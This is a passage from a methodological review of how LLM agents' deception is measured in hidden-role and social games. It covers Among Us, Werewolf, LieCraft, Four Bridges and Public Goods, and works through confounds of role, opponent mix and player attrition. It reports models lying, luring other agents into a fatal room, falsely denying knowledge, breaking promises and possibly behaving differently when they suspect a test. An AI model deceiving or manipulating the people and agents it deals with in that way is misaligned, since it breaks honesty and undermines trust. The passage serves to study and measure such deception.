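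Still, a model assigned a deceptive role doesn't have to lie. It could refuse the role, reveal it to the other players, or mislead them only through its movements. A model that readily lies when its role calls for it might also lie for a company that told it to, so its lies in the game are worth measuring.

But a model can also fail to lie because it is incompetent. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) found that models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled with the paper's hidden-role game and would announce that they were defectors. A high rate of lying in an assigned role therefore shows that a model is both willing and able to lie on request, while a low rate could mean that it is unwilling or unable. Neither rate shows what the model would do if nobody had given it a reason to deceive.

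### Ratings based on wins

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's game follows the same pattern as QUACK. Five crewmates have tasks to complete, and two impostors try to kill them. Crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject both impostors. Impostors win if they outnumber the crewmates or if 50 steps pass. The researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models in random roles.

Each model received two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess: one for deception, from its games as an impostor, and one for detection, from its games as a crewmate. All ratings start at 1,500. If an impostor has rating $R_i$ and the crewmates' average is $R_c$, its expected chance of winning is

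$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_c - R_i)/400}},$$

and after the game its rating changes by $32\,(S - E_i)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For example, an impostor rated 1,700 has a 76% chance against crewmates who average 1,500. It gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't.

Neither rating accounts for what the players said. A model can earn a high deception rating without saying anything false if it avoids witnesses or survives until time runs out. It also shares each result with the other impostor, which may be a different model. Crewmates can raise their detection rating by finishing their tasks, even if they don't identify an impostor.

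*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) compared such ratings with more direct measures. In more than 8,700 games of Among Us with 21 models, Mirakhor asked the agents for their beliefs at fixed points during meetings and used the answers to measure how well each model detected impostors and how well it deceived others when playing one. Crewmate ratings correlated with detection at 0.81, but impostor ratings correlated with deception at only 0.22. Impostor ratings correlated more strongly with survival, at 0.47. The uncertainty is large because there were only about 20 models, and a rough 95% interval around 0.22 runs from −0.25 to 0.60. Even a correlation of 0.60 would make the impostor rating a loose measure of how well a model deceives, and the rating does not measure how often it deceives.

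The two studies' results also differ for stronger models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that reasoning models had much higher deception ratings than other models but similar detection ratings, and concluded that progress favours deception. Among the open-source models in Mirakhor's study, larger ones were better at detection but not at deception. The conflict may be due to the different models tested or to the different measures, since an impostor that wins by surviving looks skilled on the first measure but not on the second.

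In *Lies We Can See*, which used a 3D version of the game, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that models that played well as imposters also tended to play well as crewmates. One would expect this if wins mostly reflect general ability.

### What players say in each role

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also had GPT-4o-mini score the agents' outputs for lying and deception. Crewmates almost never lied, and impostors sometimes told the truth, possibly to gain trust. GPT-4o-mini read each agent's context along with its output, so it may have known the agent's role.

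Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the language of the game more closely. They ran 1,100 games with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2, and had Gemini classify what the players said in meetings, first by the function of each utterance. Almost all utterances were directives, which try to get others to do something, such as check a room. Representatives, which assert that something is true, made up 1.7% of impostors' utterances and 0.5% of crewmates'. Impostors' alibis and denials are representatives, so it makes sense that their share was higher.

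Its size is doubtful, however. Gemini classified the 34,882 utterances three times, and the three labels were identical for only 40.9% of them. If each run had labelled 98% of utterances as directives, the overall share the paper reports, at least 94% would have had identical labels, so at least one run must have produced a very different breakdown. The paper also claims that impostors shifted towards assertions before an ejection, but assertions made up only 1.2% of their utterances then, compared with 1.7% overall.

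The second classification covered the type of deception, and here Gemini's labels were much more stable.

| Type | Meaning | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivocation | vague language that misleads but is technically true | 91.2% |
| Falsification | a statement the speaker knows to be false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | leaving out relevant facts | 0.7% |
| Missing | text too garbled to classify | 6.0% |

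These shares describe the mix of deception types but not how often deception happened, because the scheme has no category for honest statements. The paper's example of equivocation is a player saying they were near the storage room but didn't really see what happened. A crewmate who said this could be giving a complete and honest report.

Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections, with a correlation of 0.57. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as impostors becoming evasive under pressure. But an ejection requires a meeting, and each survivor can speak up to three times per meeting. Games with more ejections therefore contain more talk, and so more equivocation, even if nobody becomes more evasive. A better test would compare the share of each role's utterances that were evasive before and after suspicion fell on an impostor.

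### Crossing role with honesty

To separate an agent's honesty from its role, a researcher has to record the agent's role and the honesty of each statement separately. In a hypothetical game of Werewolf, two werewolves and six villagers make 100 statements each.

| | Lies | Honest statements | Share of lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Werewolves | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Villagers | 30 | 570 | 5% |
| Everyone | 150 | 650 | 18.75% |

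A researcher who treated everything a werewolf says as deceptive would report a deception rate of 25% and mislabel 110 statements, made up of the werewolves' 80 honest ones and the villagers' 30 lies. The researcher also couldn't detect drift within a role, because a werewolf that became completely honest would still count as fully deceptive.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso faced this problem when they trained classifiers to detect deception from a model's activations. In their data, deception was closely correlated with being an impostor, and they acknowledge that a classifier might simply be detecting the words "impostor" and "crewmate". One classifier separated the cases perfectly when its input included the system prompt, the instructions an agent receives at the start.

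For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors, including some from Among Us games run with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software. They sorted statements from these games by the speaker's role and by a judge's verdict on whether the speaker was lying, which gives the same four groups as in the table above. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers inserted all 1,616 examples of lying crewmates artificially. With those examples, a detector can't succeed by recognising roles alone. But the data can't be used to estimate how often crewmates lie, especially since the researchers also balanced the whole dataset to have equal numbers of lies and other statements.

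Ahn and colleagues distinguish 23 kinds of deceptive behaviour, including made-up alibis, cautious speech and wandering around like an ordinary crewmate, but annotated them only for imposters. Real crewmates also wander and speak cautiously, so without a count for crewmates, readers cannot tell how much of this behaviour comes from the imposter role.

### Letting agents choose to deceive

In LieCraft, Olson and colleagues let the agents choose their own roles. Five players go through three missions. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to cooperate or defect, and only defectors learn what everyone chose. The players then add cards that help or harm the mission, discuss the results and vote on whether to continue. At the end, the cooperators can accuse someone of defecting. Defectors earn a large bonus if they sabotage the mission and avoid a successful accusation.

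The rules stay the same across ten cover stories, including a fantasy quest and a hospital whose defectors secretly favour certain patients. Olson and colleagues tested 12 models in more than 1,000 games and separately measured how often a model chose to defect, how often its sabotage succeeded, and how accurately it accused others. The table shows how often six of the models chose to cooperate.

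| | Fantasy | Finance | Hospital | Criminal | All ten themes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 90% | 97% | 57% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 79% | 71% | 78% |
| Gemma3-12B | 92% | 31% | 82% | 66% | 73% |
| Gemma3-27B | 85% | 15% | 36% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 29% | 16% | 20% |

The gap between Claude and Gemini can't come from assigned roles, because both had the same choice. For several other models, the cover story affected behaviour more than any general tendency to cooperate or defect. Qwen2.5 usually defected on the fantasy quest and usually cooperated elsewhere, as one would expect of a model that deceives only when it recognises a game. The two Gemma models did the opposite, cooperating on the quest and defecting in finance. In the criminal theme, the mission is a crime and the other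 side is undercover law enforcement, so cooperating there is little evidence of good character.

Defecting can also be a way of following instructions, because the agents are supposed to collect points. The designers set the rewards so that, by their calculation, a careful lone defector could expect 3 to 10 points more than a cooperator, to offset the risk of getting caught. Gemini may therefore have pursued its score more single-mindedly than Claude.

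Another experiment suggests that willingness and skill are separate. Olson and colleagues modified the open models to make them less likely to refuse requests. The modified Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often, while the defection rates of Qwen and Llama changed less. But the modified models were worse at achieving their goals.

Letting models choose whether to defect makes their skill harder to compare, though. Claude had the highest rate of successful sabotage, but this rate covers only the missions where it chose to defect. If it made equally many choices in each theme, about 93% of its defections came from the fantasy and criminal themes. Gemini's were spread over all ten, so the two success rates come from different situations. Claude's rate is also based on few cases, since it would have defected in only about 50 missions at the minimum of 30 games per theme.

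Defecting also differs from lying, because a defector's main deception is its secret role, which it can often protect without saying anything false. A judge sorted the defectors' successful deceptive speech into false statements, omissions, attempts to influence the others and shifting the blame. For ten of the twelve models, false statements made up 0% of this speech after rounding, which fits poorly with the paper's claim that all the models were willing to "outright lie".

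### Managers and workers

An agent's position can affect its honesty even if no role calls for deception. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied groups of five agents playing a version of Public Goods. Each agent gets 20 tokens per round, and contributions are multiplied by 1.6. In most experiments, one agent is a manager who sees every contribution and can punish or reward the others. The manager is either permanent, elected every five rounds, or rotated every round. The researchers counted a promise as deceptive if the contribution differed from it by more than 5 tokens or 25%, so their deception rate measures how often agents broke their promises.

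The paper's main result is that managers change what agents do more than whether they lie, but agents in the groups with managers could also talk to one another, while those in the baseline groups could not. Grok contributed in 16% of agent-rounds without a manager and 100% with one. Qwen went from 0% to between 56% and 76%, but still broke 13–33% of its promises. In a separate experiment with communication alone, Grok contributed in 95% of agent-rounds and Qwen in 62%, so the managers may have added very little.

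The rates also vary widely between repetitions. Gemini contributed in 96% of agent-rounds in one experiment and 55.5% in another, although neither had a manager or communication. Each condition had only five trials, so small differences, such as the rise in GPT-4o's deception rate from 0% to 2.4% when punishment became anonymous, should carry little weight.

Seyedin and colleagues report deception by model and condition but not separately for managers and workers. Data from the groups with rotating managers could be used to make that comparison. Over 20 rounds, each of the five agents manages four times, so five trials give 100 agent-rounds as manager and 400 as worker for each model. Groups with elected managers are less useful because those running on a single model never replaced their manager, so one agent managed and the others worked for almost the whole game.

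Only the figures on private deals are broken down by position. In these deals, a voter promises a vote and a candidate promises a reward. Paying the manager a salary made such offers more common. Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok made none without a salary, and 7.2, 4.2 and 1.4 per 100 agent-rounds, respectively, with one. The agents fulfilled 18% of the deals the researchers could trace. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%, so managers look slightly more reliable.

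But managers broke a larger share of the deals they had a chance to break. A manager normally gets that chance only after the voter has kept the deal. Of every 100 deals, 51 got that far (18 fulfilled and 33 broken by managers), so managers broke about 65% of the deals they could have broken, while voters broke 39% of theirs. Managers may have been tempted because they already had the vote, but nothing here suggests that the agents who became managers were less honest to begin with.

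### When players leave the game

When players die or get voted out, the group's deception rate can change without any change in honesty. Once three villagers have left the invented Werewolf game, for instance, the rate is

$$\frac{2 \times 60\% + 3 \times 5\%}{5} = 27\%,$$

up from 18.75%. If the group had voted out a werewolf instead, the rate would have dropped to about 13%.

*The Traitors* shows how much this could matter. Each night the traitors eliminate a faithful agent, and each day the group votes someone out. With GPT-4o, 93% of traitors and 40% of faithful agents survived to the end, compared with 33% and 31% with DeepSeek-V3. These averages imply that traitors, who made up 30% of the players at the start of every game, made up about 50% of the survivors with GPT-4o and 31% with DeepSeek-V3.

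Suppose that traitors lied in 60% of their statements and faithful agents in 5% throughout, as in the Werewolf game. The group's deception rate would then have started at 21.5% for both models and risen to about 32% for GPT-4o, but only to 22% for DeepSeek. GPT-4o would appear to have become less honest, but the difference would arise because its faithful agents were worse at finding traitors. They cast 10% of their votes for traitors, compared with 56% for DeepSeek's faithful agents.

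A researcher can separate the two sources of change. Let $w$ be the share of statements that come from werewolves, and let $p_W$ and $p_V$ be the deception rates of werewolves and villagers. A bar marks the average of the early and late values, and $\Delta$ the change between them. The group's rate then changes by

$$\underbrace{\Delta w \,(\bar p_W - \bar p_V)}_{\text{change in the mix of roles}} \; + \; \underbrace{\bar w\,\Delta p_W + (1-\bar w)\,\Delta p_V}_{\text{change within roles}}.$$

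Suppose three villagers leave and the werewolves become more honest, lying in 50% of their statements instead of 60%. The werewolves' share of statements rises from 25% to 40%, and the group's lying rate rises from 18.75% to 23%. The change in the mix of roles adds 7.5 percentage points to that rate, and the change within roles subtracts 3.25. The group appears to become less honest, although the only players whose behavior changed became more honest.

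### Designing a fair comparison

If each model plays each role, differences between roles can't be mistaken for differences between models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models both lie in 60% of their statements as impostors and 5% as crewmates. If one is an impostor in half its games and the other in a fifth, their overall lying rates are 32.5% and 16%. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 400 games with Llama 3.3 and Phi 4, covering all four ways of assigning the two models to the two sides. Llama did better as an impostor and Phi better as a crewmate, so comparing them in only one role would have been misleading.

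Random assignment works too, but it produces less data on impostors. In the 2,054 games with 18 models, each model played impostor about 228 times on average and crewmate about 571 times. A researcher mainly interested in impostors can give the model that role more often, as long as the results for the two roles are kept separate. WOLF, the Werewolf benchmark, reports its rates by role.

The lying rate within one role can still change because players leave. In another invented game, one werewolf lies in 80% of its statements and the other in 40%. If the villagers eliminate the first one, the werewolves' average rate drops from 60% to 40%, although neither werewolf has changed how often it lies. Comparing early and late rounds only for agents present in both avoids this problem, but the result then describes only the survivors, who may be the more careful liars.

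A statistical model can use the other agents' data as well. The logistic model for drift needs terms for role and for the individual agent:

$$\log\frac{p_{g,i,t}}{1-p_{g,i,t}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \gamma R_{g,i} + \delta R_{g,i}\,t + u_g + a_{g,i}.$$

Here $R_{g,i}$ is 1 if agent $i$ in episode $g$ is an impostor and 0 if it is a crewmate. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how much higher an impostor's log-odds of deception are than a crewmate's in Round 0. Drift is $\beta_1$ for crewmates and $\beta_1 + \delta$ for impostors. The term $a_{g,i}$ allows some agents to be more deceptive than others throughout, so that the departure of a frequent liar doesn't look like a change in the agents that remain.

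Where agents can choose their roles, the researcher could record each choice but toss a coin to decide whether it takes effect. The choices would measure how willing each model is to deceive, and the games with assigned roles would measure how well it deceives, even if it rarely volunteers. This would remove the problem with Claude's success rate in LieCraft.

Finally, some episodes should have no deceptive role. In Among Us, all seven players could be crewmates, and the software could remove players at random so that the agents still have something to discuss. False statements in these episodes would mostly be mistakes or hearsay, so their rate gives a baseline for the ordinary games. The baseline must come from the same agents with the same software, because mistakes can be common and their rate can change with the software. In Mirakhor's version of the game, hallucinations among crewmates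 fell from 26.3% to 7.8% after he added a program that checks what agents say. Some games already have no deceptive role and need no special version. In Four Bridges, for example, Casey and colleagues give one agent a secret but give no agent the task of deceiving.

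## Separating the agent's honesty from its opponents

An agent without a deceptive role may still be honest in one group and dishonest in another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma when it played with copies of itself, but 21% when it announced first among four Claude agents. If two models faced different opponents, their deception rates may differ because of the opponents.

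An invented tournament shows how large this effect can be. A model lies in 10% of its statements to strong opponents and 50% of its statements to weak ones. Its overall rate is

$$r = \sum_j w_j r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is its rate against opponents of type $j$ and $w_j$ is the share of its statements that go to them.

| Share to strong opponents | Share to weak opponents | Overall rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
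| 80% | 20% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18% |
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42% |

The model behaves identically under both schedules, but a reader who saw only the overall rates would think they came from two models, one much more honest than the other. The opponent mix can also change during an episode. If most statements go to weak players at first and those players lose early, the model's rate could fall from 42% to 18%, which would look like a drift towards honesty.

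### How opponents affect honesty

Opponents can change how often an agent is honest through what they know, how they respond to its claims, and how strong or cooperative they seem. An agent can keep a secret by staying silent until someone suspects it has one and asks directly. It must then answer, evade or lie. If listeners disbelieve its true warnings, it has less reason to give them. It may also deceive opponents it expects to fool and keep its word to those it expects to reciprocate.

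Success in these games depends on the opponents. In the Werewolf games of *SocialGym* (2026), GPT-5-mini won 89% of the time as the werewolves against the other models in the tournament, but only 37% against itself. Win rates don't measure honesty, though, because an agent may lie just as often to opponents who catch its lies.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports experiments in which 18 models talked to a simulated customer whose initial trust the researchers varied. Without instructions to deceive, the models lied in about 24–25% of cases at every level of trust. Among the 11 models that lied often enough for a comparison, the customer's detection of lies fell from 72% at low trust to 32% at high trust. So a researcher can't assume that every difference between opponents changes the deception rate.

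### Eight models in Four Bridges

Four Bridges offers better evidence because its schedule is balanced and one of its experiments changed what the opponents knew. In this game, only the informed agent knows which of the four rooms is the death room, and every agent scores most if it has a food room to itself. Casey and colleagues ran the game in Minecraft. The four agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to cast a public, final vote for a room.

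Each of the 392 runs used four different models out of eight. Every model was informed in 49 runs and uninformed in 147, and each informed model met each of the other seven 21 times. No model could therefore look honest because it met an easy opponent more often than its other opponents. Each model still had a slightly different set of seven opponents because none faced itself, although Casey and colleagues call the opponent mixture identical for all models.

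Three language models separately labelled every message. They recorded, for example, which agent the message told to go to which room, whether it called a room dangerous, and whether the speaker claimed or denied having private knowledge. The judges weren't told who was informed, which room was the death room or how the game ended. Fixed rules then combined each judge's labels with the game log to produce a category, and the majority of the three results decided the final category. The counts below are sums of the published figures for each model.

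| Category | What the informed agent did | Runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lured | proposed the death room to another agent | 159 |
| Withheld | stayed silent, or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room | 122 |
| Bluffed | offered to take the death room, then chose another | 3 |
| Misled | made a false statement about a room or its own knowledge | 1 |
| Mixed | behaved both deceptively and honestly | 27 |
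| Redirected | steered others away from the death room without giving a reason | 13 |
| Hinted | called the death room risky | 24 |
| Disclosed | named the death room | 43 |

The first four categories count as deceptive and make up 73% of runs. The category was the same under all three judges in 346 runs. Three people also classified 24 runs, and on average they agreed with the pipeline 91% of the time on whether a run was deceptive, mixed or honest.

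| Informed model | Deceptive runs | Most common behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | Lured (82%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | Lured (90%) |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | Withheld (69%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | Lured (49%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 78% | Withheld (45%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | Lured (35%) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | Withheld (43%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | Disclosed (78%) |

Even with balanced opponents, the categories partly depend on what the other agents do. If another agent has already proposed a plan that puts somebody in the death room, the informed agent can just agree, and the run counts as Withheld instead of Lured. This is more likely to happen to a slow model, because the game continues while the model is responding. Grok was the slowest, with a median of 8.7 seconds per turn, but speed can't fully explain its silence. Agents write their opening messages before seeing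 anyone else's, and Grok opened with a plan for the others in 64% of its uninformed runs but only 2% of its informed ones.

### Telling everyone that somebody knows

In a variation called Aware, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, without revealing who. They repeated the full schedule of 392 runs.

| | Baseline | Aware |
| --- | --- | --- |
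| Deceptive runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 0% |
| Deceptive runs, Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 18% |
| Runs classed as Misled, all models | 1 | 42 |
| Honest runs in which an uninformed agent entered the death room | 88% | 0.4% |

Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models and stayed high in Claude Fable 5 and Grok. Casey and colleagues report that it fell from 78% to 1% for GLM-5.2, but one run in 49 is 2%, so the correct figure must be 0% or 2%. The models and payoffs were the same as before. A researcher who had only the Aware results would have considered GPT-5.6 Sol entirely honest in this game.

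Meanwhile, the number of runs classed as Misled rose from 1 to 42. In 39 of the 42, the informed agent denied having the information when others asked. In the baseline, nobody had a reason to ask, so an agent could withhold the information without saying anything false. Once the others knew that somebody was informed, withholding it often required a lie. The broad measure of deception fell because many agents told the truth instead, but the narrow measure rose because some lied.

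The two measures can also diverge within a single model. Grok accounted for 28 of the 42 Misled runs. Those 28 made up 57% of its Aware runs, compared with none in the baseline. Its broad deception rate started at 100% and stayed high. Counting only false statements would therefore suggest that Grok had become far less honest, while the broad rate would show little change.

The count of 42 probably understates the outright lies, because each run gets only one category. In one Aware run, Claude Fable 5 announced that it was the informed agent and named the wrong room as the death room. The run counted as Lured because Fable had also steered another agent towards the real death room. In another, GPT-5.6 Luna denied having the clue and then revealed it, which counted as Mixed. A separate yes-or-no label for false statements would avoid this problem. The researcher should also record whether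 anyone questioned the agent, since an agent that isn't asked has no opportunity to give a false denial. Denials could rise from 1 to 42 because questions become more common, even if agents answer the same share of them falsely.

Casey and colleagues suspect that pressure from the other agents' questions caused most of the change. This is plausible, but the Aware variation also changed the informed agent's instructions, telling it that the others knew someone had the information. Some agents may have disclosed before anyone asked because they expected to be found out. The researchers could check the logs for disclosures that came before the first question. A cleaner test would change the two sets of instructions separately, for example by telling the informed agent this without changing the others' instructions.

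In another variation, Lethal, Casey and colleagues told the informed agent that anyone who entered the death room would be permanently eliminated. Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 100% to 76%, while every other model stayed within ten percentage points of its baseline. The uninformed agents didn't see the warning, so they had no new reason to ask questions, and the informed agent's payoffs were unchanged. The warning may also have had little effect on models that treated the scenario as a game.

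### When listeners doubt a true warning

Honest warnings did little good in the baseline. At least one uninformed agent entered the death room in 81% of the runs where the informed agent had named it, compared with 95% of other runs. Casey and colleagues looked at 237 uninformed agents whose informed partner had been honest. Of those that voiced doubts about the warning, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of those that didn't.

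Their doubts were reasonable, because the instructions said nobody could identify the death room by looking at it, and nothing suggested that anyone had inside information. A warning could easily be a trick to keep a food room free. In the Aware variation, the agents knew a genuine warning was possible and doubted warnings less. An uninformed agent entered the death room in only 1 of the 229 honest runs.

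Skeptical agents entered the death room more often, but their doubt may not have caused the choice. An agent might question a warning because it has already committed to that room in the group's plan. Casey and colleagues checked for this and found that only 15 of the 237 agents had been assigned the death room before the first warning. Those 15 were also skeptical less often than the rest (20% against 54%). Some results for individual models rest on few cases. Grok entered the death room in 92% of cases when skeptical and 39% when not, but the first figure comes from only 12 agents. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 10%, and at most eight agents were skeptical.

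These findings concern listeners and don't show that doubt made the informed agents less honest. Each game ended after one choice, so an agent never had to decide whether to warn the others again after they ignored it. In a repeated game, it might stop giving warnings. Its honesty would then decline because of the group's reaction, and it might have kept warning a group that believed it.

Casey and colleagues caution that the rates come from one game and could change with the payoffs or the number of players. They also note that models may worry less about consequences in a game than in real use, and that people checked only 24 runs. They expect that models would deceive less if they suspected a test. The opponents were also all recent, capable models, so the balanced rates provide little evidence of how the same agents would treat much weaker ones.

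### Opponents that seem strong or cooperative

A researcher can test whether an opponent's apparent identity matters by changing only what the agent believes about the opponent. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) came close to this in a two-player, 20-round Public Goods game. GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. In some games, the researchers told both players that their opponent was another AI agent. In others, they falsely told each player that it was playing against itself.

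The false information changed contributions. When both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, GPT-4o gave 2.3 fewer points per round, out of a possible 10, when told it was playing itself. When both had instructions to be selfish, it gave 3.0 more. (The paper's text describes a decrease in both cases, but the results table shows an increase for selfish players.) The effect was mostly smaller in a second study with reworded instructions, no reminders each round and no request for reasoning, where no difference exceeded 1.3 points.

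Long and Teplica misled both players, so each also faced an opponent that behaved differently. First-round contributions would isolate the effect of the stated identity, because neither player had yet seen the other's choices. The players exchanged no messages, so the game measured cooperation rather than honesty.

An experiment with the board game So Long Sucker looks more relevant to honesty, but its evidence is weaker. Four players capture one another's chips and need allies to survive, although only one can win. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, an online article, describes 146 games played in January 2026 between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, and another 16 between four copies of Gemini.

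| Phrases used by Gemini | Against other models | Against itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "alliance bank" | 23 | 0 |
| "rotation" | 12 | 377 |
| "gaslighting" phrases | 237 | about 0 |

In the mixed games, Gemini sometimes offered to hold other players' chips in an "alliance bank" and then kept them. When it played against itself, it proposed taking turns. The article concludes that Gemini cooperates with its equals and exploits weaker players.

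Gemini's language clearly differed between the two settings, but nobody checked whether its statements were true. The 237 "gaslighting" phrases are the combined counts of "look at the board", "obviously", "as promised" and "you're hallucinating". A player can say any of these honestly, and "as promised" may well follow a promise the player has kept. The counts also aren't adjusted for how much Gemini spoke. If Gemini held one seat in each mixed game, it said "alliance bank" about once for every six seats. At that rate, one would expect around ten mentions in the 64 seats of the self-play games. There were none, which suggests a real difference, but if a few long conversations produced most of the 23 mentions in the mixed games, the absence could easily be chance.

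The article also cites Gemini's even win rate of about 25% in self-play as a sign of fair behaviour, but when four copies of one model play and one must win, they average 25% however ruthlessly they behave. The evidence that Gemini dominated weaker models has also weakened. Its win rate in the longest mixed games was 90% in the original article but is 70% in a later version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*. The later version adds 607 games against people, in which "alliance bank" appeared only seven times. It suggests that the models either changed their strategy or lost before they could use it. If they lost first, their opponents would have removed Gemini's opportunity to deceive without changing its inclination to do so.

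To test the claim properly, a researcher would record every promise to return chips and check whether Gemini returned them. The researcher could then compare the rate of broken promises across opponents in games of equal length.

### Balanced pairings

The most direct remedy is to have every model play every opponent equally often, as in Four Bridges. In the invented tournament, the model would have a rate of 30% if it faced equal shares of strong and weak opponents, whichever model it was compared with. If the schedule was unequal but included every pairing, the researcher can calculate the model's rate against each opponent and average those rates with equal weights. This doesn't work if some pairs never met.

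The number of runs needed rises quickly with the number of models. With $k$ models, there are $k(k-1)$ combinations of speaker and listener, or 56 for eight models and 240 for sixteen. Each Four Bridges run covers three combinations, because the informed agent has three opponents. Giving each combination 21 meetings takes 392 runs with eight models but would take 1,680 with sixteen. Adding a model later also changes the mix of opponents for all the others, so their old averages are no longer comparable with new ones.

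Opponents should rotate between episodes, not between rounds. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that the cooperation that models sustain in repeated games "deteriorates drastically when co-players vary". An agent that meets a new partner every round loses the chance to build trust or retaliate. The resulting change in its honesty would reflect this change in the rules rather than the original game.

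An average over a balanced pool can hide large differences in how honest a model is with different opponents. A model that lies to everyone 30% of the time gets the same score as one that lies to half its opponents 60% of the time and never to the rest. The published results should therefore include the rate for each opponent, with its interval. With 21 meetings per opponent and a rate of 50%, a 95% interval extends about 21 percentage points either way, so the study could detect only large differences between opponents.

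### Fixed opponents

A researcher can also give every model the same opponents instead of varying them evenly. The simplest opponents follow a script. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 100-round prisoner's dilemmas in which Fontana and colleagues set some older models against opponents that defected at fixed rates. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) includes one opponent that always cooperates and another that always defects. An agent trained for that study cooperated with the first and defected against the second, so testing it against only one would have been misleading.

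Scripts are particularly useful for measuring drift because they can hold the opponents' behaviour constant across rounds. In an announce-then-act game, for example, four scripted players could keep their word in all ten rounds. If the agent started breaking its word in round 4, it couldn't be retaliating for a broken promise. In a second set of episodes, the scripted players could break their word from round 3 onwards. The difference between the two sets would measure how the agent responds to betrayal.

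Scripted players work less well in games with free conversation. They can't sensibly answer unexpected questions, and their odd replies may lead the agent to realise it is being tested, which could change how it behaves. Players who always keep their promises are also rare in practice, so an agent's honesty towards a scripted promise-keeper may not carry over to ordinary opponents.

A fixed model with fixed instructions can play the opponent in games that require conversation. Casey and colleagues used three copies of Gemma 4 31B as the uninformed agents when they tested ways to make the informed agent, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest. The unmodified Qwen deceived in 86% of runs. The rate was 6% for a version trained for honesty, and 0% when they strongly altered the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. These rates are comparable because all versions faced the same opponents.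 Casey and colleagues warn against comparing them with the rates of the eight frontier models, which faced different opponents on a different hosting setup.

The same opponent model can respond differently to different agents. Gemma voiced doubts in 4% of cases after the altered model's warnings and in 37% after the trained model's shorter warnings. By the end of the discussion, the two versions therefore faced opponents that behaved differently, partly because of their own messages. A researcher who wants to remove this difference can save the game just before the agent speaks and give each model the same history. The drawback is that the agent then continues a conversation it didn't help create.

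### Speaker, listener and pair effects

A statistical model can estimate how much of the variation comes from the speaker and how much from the listener. Psychologists use the Social Relations Model for this purpose, and *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) draws on it to argue that an agent's messages depend on its particular partner as well as its role. Koster, Leckie and colleagues (2019), in *Methods and Software for the Multilevel Social Relations Model*, explain how to fit it to yes-or-no outcomes. Adapted to the logistic model for drift, it is

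$$\log\frac{p_{i,j,t}}{1-p_{i,j,t}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + a_i + b_j + c_{i,j},$$

where $p_{i,j,t}$ is the probability that model $i$ deceives model $j$ in round $t$. The terms $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are the starting level and the drift, as before. The others are:

- the speaker effect $a_i$, which is high if model $i$ deceives everyone more than other models do
- the listener effect $b_j$, which is high if model $j$ receives more deception from everyone
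- the pair effect $c_{i,j}$, which is high if $i$ deceives $j$ more than the other two effects predict

In the model from the invented tournament, let $\beta_0 = -1.4$ and suppose that the speaker is average, so $a_i = 0$. In Round 0, a strong listener with $b_j = -0.8$ gives log-odds of −2.2, or a deception rate of 10%. A weak listener with $b_j = 1.2$ gives −0.2, or 45%. To reach the observed 50%, this pair's log-odds must include an additional effect of 0.2. Most of the gap between 10% and 50% therefore comes from how speakers in general treat these two listeners rather than from anything specific to this speaker.

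The size of the pair effects determines whether an honesty ranking makes sense. Without pair effects, the most honest speaker is the most honest towards every listener, and the choice of opponents changes the honesty rates but not the order. If the pair effects are large, one model may be more honest towards strong opponents and another towards weak ones, so their order depends on which opponents are in the pool.

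Koster and colleagues apply the method to advice among 33 employees of a technology firm. About 14% of the variation came from how readily employees sought advice, 43% from how often others sought advice from them, and 43% from the particular pair. None of the studies described here includes a comparable split for the honesty of language-model agents.

Estimating these effects requires a lot of data. With one yes-or-no observation per speaker and listener, a pair effect can't be distinguished from chance, so each pair has to meet repeatedly. The same models must also appear as both speakers and listeners to show whether models that deceive often are often deceived. Eight models provide only eight speaker effects, which is few for estimating how much models vary in general. The standard version assumes that the effects stay constant over time. A study of drift would need further terms, such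 as a separate slope for each speaker, and even versions without them can take hours to fit.

Group conversation adds another difficulty because a public message has several listeners. Four Bridges publishes one category per run, which doesn't show whom the informed agent deceived. But the judges' labels for individual messages record which agent a plan sent to which room, so a researcher could use them to check whether a model tends to send particular opponents to the death room.

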